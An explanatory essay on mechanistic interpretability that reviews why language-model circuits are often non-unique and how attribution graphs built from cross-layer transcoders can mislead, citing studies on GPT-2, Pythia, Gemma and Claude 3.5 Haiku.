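Philosophers of science have a fairly standard account of what such a description should contain. As Williams and colleagues summarise it, a mechanism is a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces a phenomenon. To explain something mechanistically, one has to identify the parts, find out what each does, and show how together they produce the behaviour. A list of features provides candidates for the parts. Williams and colleagues also stress that one can't discover a part's role by looking only inside it, because the role is what the part contributes to the behaviour of the whole.

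Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, break this down into questions that a researcher can test separately. They recommend treating even the choice of unit (a neuron, a feature or a circuit) as a hypothesis. The researcher then asks whether the model uses the information in the unit, what operation the unit performs, how its role fits with those of other units, and what stays the same across conditions and training runs. The method of measurement affects all the answers.

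They use zebra finches to illustrate the difference between having an effect and having a role. Temporarily silencing a certain brain region disrupts the bird's singing at once. If researchers destroy the region permanently, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. The temporary silencing had upset other regions that depended on this one, so its immediate effect exaggerated the region's own contribution. Steering with a latent or ablating it presents the same difficulty, because the change in the output also reflects how the later layers react to an unusual activation.

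An experiment with mice shows that disrupting parts can reveal how they are organised. While a trained mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in both halves of a motor area show activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to its normal course. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay. Each half could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Labelling the neurons in either half "movement plan" would have been accurate but would not have revealed this arrangement.

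Hu and colleagues also see a warning in the history of neuroscience. When researchers found neurons that responded to faces, some thought these neurons explained how the brain represents objects. Later work showed that many neurons carry such information jointly, and that their activity changes in structured ways over time. The face neurons were real and important parts of the system, since interfering with them affects the perception of faces, but the early researchers had overestimated how much they explained.

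The charge of reification holds against similar overestimates in AI. A complete list of labelled latents would not be a complete account of a model, because it could omit tacit knowledge and couldn't show how the parts work together. A label based on one set of texts doesn't establish what a latent means in all texts. Attributing a model's understanding to a concept feature also doesn't explain that understanding.

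Narrower claims about a latent can be true even if its label is wrong. Ronge and colleagues' "coff" latent is mislabelled, but it is active on a certain piece of spelling, and suppressing it makes the model avoid "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral. Both findings would hold even if another SAE divided the same activations differently. Showing that the latent is part of the mechanism by which Llama writes about coffins would also require showing what it does without steering, which later parts of the model depend on it, and whether other parts take over when it is removed.

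## Whether a behaviour has one circuit or many

A latent may not be a real part of the model even if its label is correct. To explain a behaviour, researchers also have to find out which parts work together to produce it. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, many different circuits passed the usual tests for the same behaviour in the same model, although researchers usually speak of "the circuit" for a behaviour as if there were only one. Some of this variety comes from the search methods, so the circuit researchers find depends partly on how they look for it.

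### Patching one pair of prompts

Much of the evidence concerns sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called this task *indirect object identification* and studied how GPT-2 Small does it. On 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The gap between the two scores, before the model converts them into probabilities, averaged 3.56.

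*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes activation patching as three runs of the model. In the *clean run*, the model processes the original sentence and the researcher saves all the activations. In the *corrupted run*, it processes a similar sentence without the crucial information, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to", where no name occurs twice. In the *patched run*, it processes the original sentence with one component's activation copied from the corrupted run. Suppose the gap between "Mary" and "John" is 3.5 in the clean run and 2.3 after the researcher patches one attention head at the last token. The head's information about these names therefore contributed 1.2 to the gap on this pair of prompts. The researcher can also patch from the clean run into the corrupted one to see whether a component is enough to restore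 the answer.

Wang and colleagues used a refinement called *path patching*, which changes what a head sends only along chosen connections. They began with the heads that directly affected the final scores, then worked backwards through the heads that influenced those. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads. At the second "John", some of these heads attend to the first "John" and record where the repeated name is. Others bring this information to the last token, where it turns the attention of the *name mover heads* away from "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two *negative name movers* lower the score of the name they attend to.

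### Three tests of a circuit

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit C by knocking out every head outside it and measuring F(C), the average gap between the two names. For the whole model M, F(M) is 3.56. In the table, K is any set of heads removed from both C and M.

| Test | What it requires | Result for the 26 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | F(C) is close to F(M) | The circuit reached 87% of the model's score |
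| Completeness | F(C without K) stays close to F(M without K), whatever K is | For the worst K they found, the two differed by 3.09 |
| Minimality | For each head, there is some K after whose removal the head clearly matters | Every head was worth at least 1% of the model's score |

The completeness test is meant to detect duplicates. If a model has two separate circuits that can each produce the answer, either one alone is perfectly faithful. But if K is the whole of that circuit, removing K leaves the model working and the circuit unable to do the task. Something similar happened when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers. The gap fell by only 5%, because eight other heads, which they called *backup name movers*, were now supplying the name. They added these heads to the circuit, but it still failed the hardest version of the completeness test, with a score of 3.09. They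 also left the MLP layers untouched throughout, although the model can't do the task without them.

### Counting every explanation in a small network

Nobody can check every possible circuit in a language model, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

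One of two kinds of search, called *where-then-what*, finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour, then works out what each neuron in it computes. This search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. The circuits had an average of 536 interpretations each. An interpretation assigns a logical operation, such as AND or OR, to every neuron in a way that fits the neuron's activations.

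A simpler network with two neurons, p and q, shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Let p be the sum of the inputs, let q be ReLU(p − 0.5), and let the output be 3p − 4q:

| Inputs | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

We can read a high p as "at least one input is 1" and a high q as "both inputs are 1", so that the output is 1 when the first is true and the second is false. With different cut-offs, p can instead stand for "both" and q for "at least one", which fits every row of the table equally well.

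Patching can distinguish these two interpretations. If we take q = 1.5 from the run with two 1s and insert it into a run with one 1, the output is 3 − 6 = −3, which counts as 0. The first interpretation predicts this. The second predicts that the output stays at 1, because q still means "at least one" and p still means "not both".

A *what-then-where* search uses this kind of test from the start. The researcher picks an algorithm, looks for neurons that could hold each of its variables, and changes a variable and its neurons together to see whether the algorithm and the network still agree. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR on their example network and found 159 ways of placing the variables, across both algorithms, that passed every such test. This suggests that causal tests can rule out some explanations and still leave more than one.

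As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four operations. A small piece of a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts exaggerate the variety somewhat. The first search accepted any circuit that gave the right answers, so adding a useless connection to a perfect circuit could produce another perfect circuit. Choosing the smallest circuit would remove such copies, but Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity didn't single out one explanation. They also doubt that a difference of one neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm. They leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique.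 Several explanations may be enough for someone who only wants to predict and control a network, but finding out which algorithm it runs requires stricter criteria than the field now uses.

### Rival circuits in language models

GPT-2 has far more components than these toy networks, and the problem persists there even though training also gives the model far more to do. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in GPT-2 by adding a penalty for reusing connections from a circuit already found. For the indirect-object task, they found two circuits that were each 100% accurate when every other connection was set to zero. One had 1,158 connections, the other 1,289, and they shared 96. Twenty circuits found this way had only 11 connections in common, and the pattern was similar on eight other benchmark tasks.

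Chen and colleagues explain this by the number of ways to choose a circuit. A model's output is roughly a sum of many contributions, and just 30 contributions have over a billion subsets. Many subsets will have nearly the same sum, and small differences don't matter as long as "Mary" still scores higher than "John".

The two circuits are less independent than their small overlap suggests. They share 96 connections, about twice the 46 expected from two random sets of the same sizes. And if each could do the task alone inside the model, the second should still work when the first is removed. Removing the first leaves 93% of the second's connections in place, yet the model then picks the right name only 46% of the time. This is partly by design, because the search rewards circuits whose removal breaks the task. The second circuit must either depend on the 96 shared connections or work only when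 the rest of the network is switched off.

The smallest circuit they found suggests that a circuit can also succeed by a method the full model doesn't use. It has three connections: from the word vectors to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of a head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. On its own it picks the right name 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover, which in the full model lowers the right name's score. With nothing reaching its queries and keys, the head probably attends about equally to every word. It would then lower the score of "John" roughly twice as much as that of "Mary", because "John" occurs twice. If so, the circuit gets the answer right without any of the steps that Wang and colleagues described, and its accuracy is poor evidence that GPT-2 works the way the circuit does.

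Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of random words, producing D after A B C D … A B C. The researchers divided words into four groups by how often they occur in the Pythia models' training data, added a mixed control group, and searched for circuits in five models, three times per group. The 75 circuits looked specialised, and those for rare words were larger. But connections found only with rare words helped just as much on common ones, and the connections shared by most groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. Activations were also interchangeable between groups. The circuits found for different groups therefore seem to describe the same computation.

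Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could detect a real difference between circuits. They trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised word after another cue. Ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components. Using the same method, they found circuits that differed in structure and in what they could do. However, the method could have missed differences in accuracy of less than about one to three percentage points, and it didn't distinguish between token positions.

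These results don't really conflict. Makou and colleagues ran a standard search repeatedly and found variations on a common core, while Chen and colleagues searched for circuits that avoided the core as far as possible. The first approach is a better guide to what an ordinary search will find, and the second shows what kinds of circuit can pass the tests.

### What to put in place of a removed part

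When researchers knock out a head, they have to replace its output with something. *Zero ablation* uses zeros, *mean ablation* uses the head's average output over a set of prompts, and *resample ablation* uses its output on another prompt, as in the example with Alice, Tom and Peter. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output. They took their averages over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary indirect-object sentences would have kept the information that one name was repeated.

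Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of these on one scale. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 1 on a false one with otherwise identical wording. With m as the midpoint, 2.5, and Δ as the change from the first value to the second, −3, setting the neuron to v amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Leaving the neuron at 4 gives λ = 1, the midpoint gives 0, and a complete swap to 1 gives −1. Setting it to zero gives −1.67, well past the complete swap. But if the neuron's two values were 1 and −2, setting it to zero would give 0.33 and leave a third of the distinction in place. Zero ablation therefore sets λ to a different value for each neuron and even for each prompt.

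The circuit a search finds can depend heavily on how the search is run. Chen and colleagues ran an established search method on the indirect-object task, using the same threshold for keeping a connection throughout. The circuits had 353 connections on average when they replaced activations with those from another prompt, but 2,195 when they used zeros. Changing the order in which the method examined heads within a layer also changed the circuit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

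### Self-repair

The backup name movers are an example of *self-repair*, in which later components make up for a removed one. Self-repair can hide important heads from a search. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 Small's heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model. By this measure, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, barely better than chance. The figure rose to 94% when the paper instead ranked heads by how much more they mattered after the name movers were removed.

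Ahmad and colleagues propose that the compensating parts were active all along, rather than being backup heads that switch on when another head is removed. Suppose one head adds 4 to the score of the right name, and a later component always subtracts half of what the head adds. The total is 2. If we remove the head, the later component has nothing to subtract, and the total falls to 0. The head contributed 4, but removing it lowered the total by only 2, which makes it look as though another component started compensating.

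They tested this in four language models that judged statements true or false. They weakened the one or two neurons that carried most of the judgement by graded doses and measured the contribution of later components. If a component were a spare that switched on, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. For 68 of 81 components, the contribution changed in a straight line with the dose, and 52 of these opposed the original neurons. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test behaved this way, and all seven were opponents. The straight line held only within the normal range of activations. They also selected the 81 components for writing words for truth or falsity, so other kinds of repair may exist.

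*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) did find both effects. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from Pythia 410M, one at a time, heads that suppress copying gradually stopped suppressing it, as Ahmad and colleagues would expect. But backup heads also increased their contribution. Under either explanation, removing a head can understate what it normally contributes, whereas silencing the zebra finches' brain region overstated what that region contributes.

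### Adding up over token positions

Many automatic circuit searches give each connection one score for the whole prompt by adding its scores at every token. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, show that this can go wrong in two ways. First, a connection that scores 100 at one token and −100 at another has a total of zero, so the search discards it despite its large effects. Second, a connection that scores 2 at one token and nothing elsewhere ranks below one that scores 1.5 at two tokens. On the indirect-object task, cancellation changed 17% of the top 1% of connections, while using a different sample of prompts changed about 4%. The second problem had an effect of almost the same size as cancellation.

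A circuit that ignores position also includes unnecessary connections. The heads that detect a repeated name act at the second "John", but a search that ignores position has to keep them at every token or at none. Haklay and colleagues scored each connection separately at each position, including connections that carry information from one token to another. On a task where GPT-2 Small has to name a year later than the one in the prompt, their circuits were about as faithful as circuits that ignore position, with orders of magnitude fewer connections.

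That works easily only if every prompt has the same length. When lengths varied, they divided prompts into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. Language models could write and apply these labels about as well as people. But whoever writes the labels assumes in advance which positions play the same role.

### How much of the variety is noise

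A circuit based on a sample of prompts is a statistical estimate, so it can vary with the sample. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that the effect of a single connection in GPT-2 Small varied between prompts by about half its average, even with exact patching. When they estimated the effect with the fast approximations that most searches use, it varied by more than its average.

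They then drew new samples from the same data, with repeats, and measured the overlap between the resulting circuits as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. The average over models and tasks was 0.56, or about 72 shared connections for two circuits of 100 connections each. Paraphrasing the prompts gave 0.80, or about 89 shared connections. Changing the method reduced the overlap far more. In Llama 3.2 1B, the circuits found under two settings for the indirect-object task shared only one connection. Those circuits also gave a different answer from the model on about 69% of prompts, so this case shows a failed search rather than two good explanations of the same behaviour.

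Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-uniqueness. Better estimates or more data could reduce instability, but non-uniqueness would remain even with unlimited data. They recommend that researchers publish the average overlap along with a circuit, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling the circuit stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) goes further and aims to guarantee that a circuit won't change when someone swaps in equivalent examples.

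*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that a modified search method reduced some of this instability, giving more consistent circuits on new samples without making them less faithful. It also found that different sentence templates activated different circuits, so a search over mixed templates averages circuits that should be kept separate. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that a circuit found on one variant of a task can fail on another, and recommends grouping prompts by how the model processes them before looking for circuits.

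Stricter tests of a circuit can help too. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when Chen and colleagues required circuits only to choose the right name, and by 34% when they required circuits to match the model's probabilities for every word in the vocabulary. A stricter test also keeps only the connections that are part of the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that many evaluations keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, which raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid most of the differences between circuits.

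### Shared heads and different levels of description

Whether two circuits are different also depends on the size of the parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers with circuits made of individual neurons. The large parts recurred across examples of the same task, but unrelated tasks used mostly the same MLP layers. The neurons differed both between tasks and between examples of the same task. A diagram of large parts is therefore reproducible but not very specific to the task, while a diagram of neurons is more specific but less reproducible.

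Attention heads also take part in several tasks. Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Merullo and colleagues, in which the circuits for identifying indirect objects and for naming the colours of objects shared about 78% of their heads in GPT-2 Medium. In another study they cite, heads identified by their role in continuing repeated patterns were enough for over 90% accuracy on several steps of reasoning in Llama 2 7B. This reuse makes circuits less modular, because changing a circuit for one task is likely to affect the others, but it is also evidence of organisation. If a head does the same operation in two tasks, a description of that operation, such as "copies the word it attends to", fits the head better than the name of either task.

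Two descriptions can also be correct at different levels. "Find the repeated name and output the other one" may be true of GPT-2 Small even if several sets of heads can carry it out. Makou and colleagues cite work in which a name mover head received quite different signals under different sentence templates but kept its overall role. A difference in levels doesn't explain everything Méloux and colleagues found in their XOR networks, since they compared explanations at the same level and some contained different algorithms. They do note that physicists accept a similar situation, because the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions.

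### What is left of "the circuit"

Because a behaviour can have more than one faithful circuit, finding one doesn't show that the model uses no other, that each connection in it is necessary, or that removing it will remove the behaviour. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads that supplied the right name, the effect fell by only 5%. Anyone trying to disable a dangerous ability by removing its circuit should expect the same difficulty. Two different circuit diagrams also don't show that a model does a task in two ways, unless each circuit fails where the other works.

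The model could still have an organised mechanism. If any random set of connections could do the task, searches would not keep finding circuits with a common core, and removing a few connections would do less damage. Chen and colleagues, who argue most strongly against unique circuits, found that removing any two of the three connections in their smallest circuit from the full model cut its accuracy from 100% to about 31%. They still regard the circuits they find as causally relevant.

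An incomplete circuit can predict a model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a model that relies on detecting the repeated name should make more mistakes if both names are repeated. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before John gives something away, and GPT-2 Small then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time. When the extra sentence was about John, it did so only 0.4% of the time. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, and that some heads behaved in ways their account didn't cover. But the prediction depended on the model detecting repeated names, and didn't require those 26 heads to be the only ones that could do it.

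## What attribution graphs hold fixed

The circuits in the last section explain how a model performs a task, and researchers found them by testing many similar prompts. An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known method for building these graphs in March 2025. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. The method replaces some parts of the model and freezes others, so how much a graph proves depends on what those parts leave out.

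### Replacing the MLPs

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents each read from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x₃ is the residual stream entering the third MLP, then

a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

The vector a₃ holds the activations of the latents that read from layer 3, and ŷ₃ is the transcoder's estimate of what the third MLP adds to the residual stream. The matrix D₁₃ holds the directions that latents from layer 1 write into layer 3. Training minimises the squared difference between the estimates and the real MLP outputs, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

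Ameisen and colleagues let latents write to many layers because models often seem to repeat a computation. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from a separate transcoder for each layer contained a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer version merged them into latents at layer 1, which makes the graph much easier to read.

Ameisen and colleagues tested how much a transcoder captures by running an 18-layer research model with a 10-million-latent transcoder in place of its MLPs. The altered model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard, because they used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. On average, 88 latents were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 11.5%. A 30-million-latent transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an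 error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 latents active per token.

### Freezing one prompt

A replacement model that gives a different output from the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, its normalisation denominators, and the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's estimate. They then run the replacement with the recorded patterns and denominators, and add the differences back as constants. Every activation and output then matches the original exactly on that prompt.

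The match is exact by construction, so it isn't evidence that the transcoder is right. Even a useless transcoder would produce an exact match, because the added differences would correct all of its errors.

Freezing attention patterns and normalisation denominators also makes the direct effects between latents linear. Normally, doubling the residual stream roughly doubles the denominator that normalises it, and changing the stream can change where attention heads attend. With the denominator fixed at 4, normalisation multiplies by 0.25. With a fixed attention pattern, a head multiplies vectors by constants and adds them. The only remaining nonlinear step is the threshold that determines whether each latent is active.

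The strength of the edge from a source latent s to a target latent t is

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s → t) is a sum over all the paths from s to t that don't pass through another latent. To find a path's weight, one takes the direction that s writes, leaves it unchanged wherever the path stays in the residual stream, and multiplies it by the attention weight and the head's value and output matrices wherever the path goes through a head. The inner product of the result with the encoder direction of t gives the weight. All the edges into t add up to its input before the threshold.

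A graph has four kinds of node: latents, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the candidate output tokens, and *error nodes*, which stand for the added differences. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to the nodes and edges that most influence the output. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes, and the remaining graph still accounts for about 80% of the behaviour. They then group similar latents by hand into *supernodes*, such as one made up of three latents that respond to the word "digital".

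### A graph with three nodes

Suppose an attribution graph for "Anna opened the door with her" has a latent for doors at the token "door", a latent for door-opening tools at "her", and an output node for "key".

The door latent has an activation of 2, and two heads carry its contribution to "her". One has an attention weight of 0.5 on "door", and what it copies matches the tool latent's encoder direction with a strength of 1.2. The other has an attention weight of 0.25 and a strength of −0.4. This gives

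w(door → tool) = 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5

A(door → tool) = 2 × 0.5 = 1

If the tool latent has a threshold of 0.4 and no other inputs, its activation is 1. If its weight to "key" is 3 and the door latent's direct weight to "key" is 0.25, the two edges into "key" are 3 and 0.5, and the score for "key" is 3.5.

The graph also predicts the effect of changing a latent. Halving the door latent to 1 should halve the tool latent to 0.5 and reduce the score for "key" to 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. But if the door latent falls to 0.6, the tool latent's input is 0.3, which is below its threshold. The tool latent then switches off, and the score is 0.15 instead of the linear prediction of 1.05.

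The frozen quantities create a larger problem. In the real model, halving the door latent might also halve the first head's attention to "door". The weight from door to tool would then be 0.25 × 1.2 − 0.1 = 0.2, the tool latent would get an input of 0.2 and switch off, and "key" would score about 0.25 instead of 1.75. The graph can't show this because it holds the attention weight fixed at 0.5.

### Why attention went where it did

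Sometimes the attention pattern is the whole explanation for a model's output. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph shows that the output came from the earlier "Sally", which is easy to guess, but not why the model attended to that token.

A multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended gave a similar result. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, not to anything about 1945. The published graphs are a favourable sample, because Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention wasn't central, and they report many other prompts for which the graphs were "essentially useless".

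In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found a way to explain the patterns. Before the scores at different positions compete, a head's attention score is a product of the residual stream at the query position, a fixed matrix W, and the residual stream at the key position. If both streams are sums of latent directions v multiplied by activations a, the score is a sum of terms of the form

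aᵢaⱼ(vᵢᵀWvⱼ)

with one term for each pair of a query-side and a key-side latent, plus terms for biases and errors. For "Aunt Sally", the important terms suggested that the heads look for any name, and more specifically for the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the key-side latents for such names in the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

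They had to intervene on between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get this effect, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They suspect that later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. This would be another case of self-repair, and a graph with frozen attention can't show it.

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that latents at "banana" fed into both answers and didn't differ in any way that explained why the answers differed, but different attention heads carried their contribution. One group of heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another when it clashed. Replacing a "yellow" latent with a "red" one on the query side of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to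 check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The study found no clear evidence that the model works out the colour of a banana and compares it with the colour in the question. An ordinary attribution graph adds up all the heads on an edge, so it would have hidden the main difference between the two banana prompts.

The repair has limitations. To identify which heads carry an edge, Kamath and colleagues used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, which makes effects through the MLPs nonlinear. The method also explains attention scores but not the resulting attention pattern. A position with a score of 3 gets 79% of the attention if two other positions score 1 each, but only 26% if one of those scores rises to 4. A researcher still has to check the other positions by hand to see what the head might have attended to instead.

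Researchers outside Anthropic can now build both kinds of graph. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is a free library that makes the original kind for open models such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes an online tool based on work by the OpenMOSS research team. So far, the tool has graphs for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. They include extra nodes for attention and list the pairs of latents that led each of these nodes to attend from one position to another.

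### Error nodes and silent latents

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. It can be an important cause of the output, but the graph doesn't show what it represents or what produced it. The errors probably aren't just noise, since *What is the functional role of SAE errors* found that similar errors carried information about whether a subject was plural.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the model's computation an attribution graph explains. The *completeness score* is the share of the input to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. The stricter *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. In one example graph, for a phrase ending in "available via telephone", the scores were 0.80 and 0.61. Most individual steps were explained, but about two fifths of the influence on the output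 could not be traced to the prompt. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the replacement score for the same prompt was only 0.37.

Error nodes can be a much bigger problem on unusual prompts. When someone asked Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal. Kamath and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to trace how the model had marked "1945" as the correct answer. Safety researchers would most want explanations for prompts like the scrambled request, but transcoders are likely to do badly on such prompts because little in the training data resembles them.

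A graph also leaves out inactive latents, even if their inactivity explains the answer. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, and latents for familiar people suppress them. When the prompt mentions Michael Jordan, the latents for being unable to answer are inactive, so they don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues identified them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". A researcher with only the Jordan graph would have had to guess which of tens of millions of inactive latents to add.

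### Checking a graph against the model

To test a graph, Ameisen and colleagues change latents in the original model and check whether the results match the graph's predictions. In one of their best examples, Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the graph handles the last digit. Latents for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a latent for the combination, which promotes answers ending in 5. Other paths estimate the rough size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" latents, the last-digit path collapsed, the size paths stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95.

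That is good evidence for two separate paths. The specific answers don't clearly support more than that. Although 98 has the last digit of 9 + 9, by the same logic suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, and the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such details.

These tests are easier to pass than they look. The researchers freeze attention patterns while they intervene, so the tests can't reveal the problem with "key" in the three-node example. With attention frozen, an intervention is also almost certain to confirm the direct edges, because those edges come from the same fixed weights. Only the indirect effects are a real test, such as whether suppressing A reduces C through B. The researchers also usually change a whole supernode at once, often by more than its original activation, and choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect.

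A broader test on 20 prompts ablated each latent in the graph in turn and measured the change in later latents. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence the graph predicted was 0.72, so the graphs are fairly good at distinguishing strong influences from weak ones over a few layers.

Another check applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The changes differed more at each further layer, especially in size, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators are the cause. Larger dictionaries, which reconstruct the activations better, were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the changes and clearly worse at predicting their size.

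### The right output by the wrong route

An attribution graph can be wrong even if it has no error nodes. For example, the transcoder for Olah's absolute-value network memorised the input (1, 1, 1, 0, …). An attribution graph for that input would trace the first output through the memorised latent to all three 1s, although that output depends only on the first input. The reconstruction would be nearly perfect, so the graph would contain no sign of the mistake. Olah found that such latents appear when the same input is repeated often in the transcoder's training and the training also favours using few latents. Both conditions are normal when researchers train transcoders on internet text.

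Olah also gives a reason to expect limited damage. A transcoder has to match the model's real state after every layer. By analogy, two sorting programs that had to match each other's memory after every step would probably be the same program. This reasoning applies less strongly to cross-layer transcoders, because a single latent can write the results of several successive steps.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) found such shortcuts using a network with two MLP layers that determines whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The first layer checks each pair, and the second combines the results. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without using any latents in the second layer. Four of its first-layer latents each activated on one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes,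 and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered the two steps.

The reason is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the length of the vector formed by joining all of a latent's output directions. If one latent writes a direction of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length √4 = 2. Four separate latents, each writing to one layer, would have lengths totalling 4. The penalty is therefore lower when early latents do as much as possible, whether or not the model works that way.

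Results from real models fit this argument. A cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers.

The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma recites the MIT software licence, in which "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Separate transcoders showed general latents for lists of present-tense verbs working together with latents for words about selling. Suppressing the verb latents changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence, so they weren't specific to the memorised text. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these verb latents, and in it the recitation looked like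 pure memorisation.

Nobody knows which account is right, and the study concedes that the intermediate step may be an artefact of using separate transcoders. Its strongest result comes from a network with only 16 possible inputs, where a lookup table is far easier to learn than in a language model. The study's preferred remedy is to penalise a latent separately for each layer it writes to. A commenter who tried this on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active latents were distributed over the layers. Some commenters questioned whether a shortcut matters if it gives the right outputs. It matters at least for graphs, because the shortcut graph has no edge from the checked pairs to the answer, even though the real network can no longer answer correctly when that connection is cut.

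### From one prompt to the model

Even a faithful graph describes only what happened on one prompt, though some of its numbers apply to other prompts too. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* had already shown that transcoder circuits split into a part that depends on the input and a part that doesn't. In the edge formula, a_s changes with every prompt. The weight of a path that stays within the residual stream is the same for all prompts, apart from normalisation. But the weight of a path through an attention head includes the attention pattern for that prompt, such as the 0.5 in the three-node example.

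Ameisen and colleagues found it difficult to read the general circuit from the fixed weights, because millions of latents share the same residual stream and their directions overlap. Many large weights connect latents that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. Scaling each connection by how often its two latents are active together removes many of these spurious links, but it also discards cases in which one latent reliably prevents another from becoming active.

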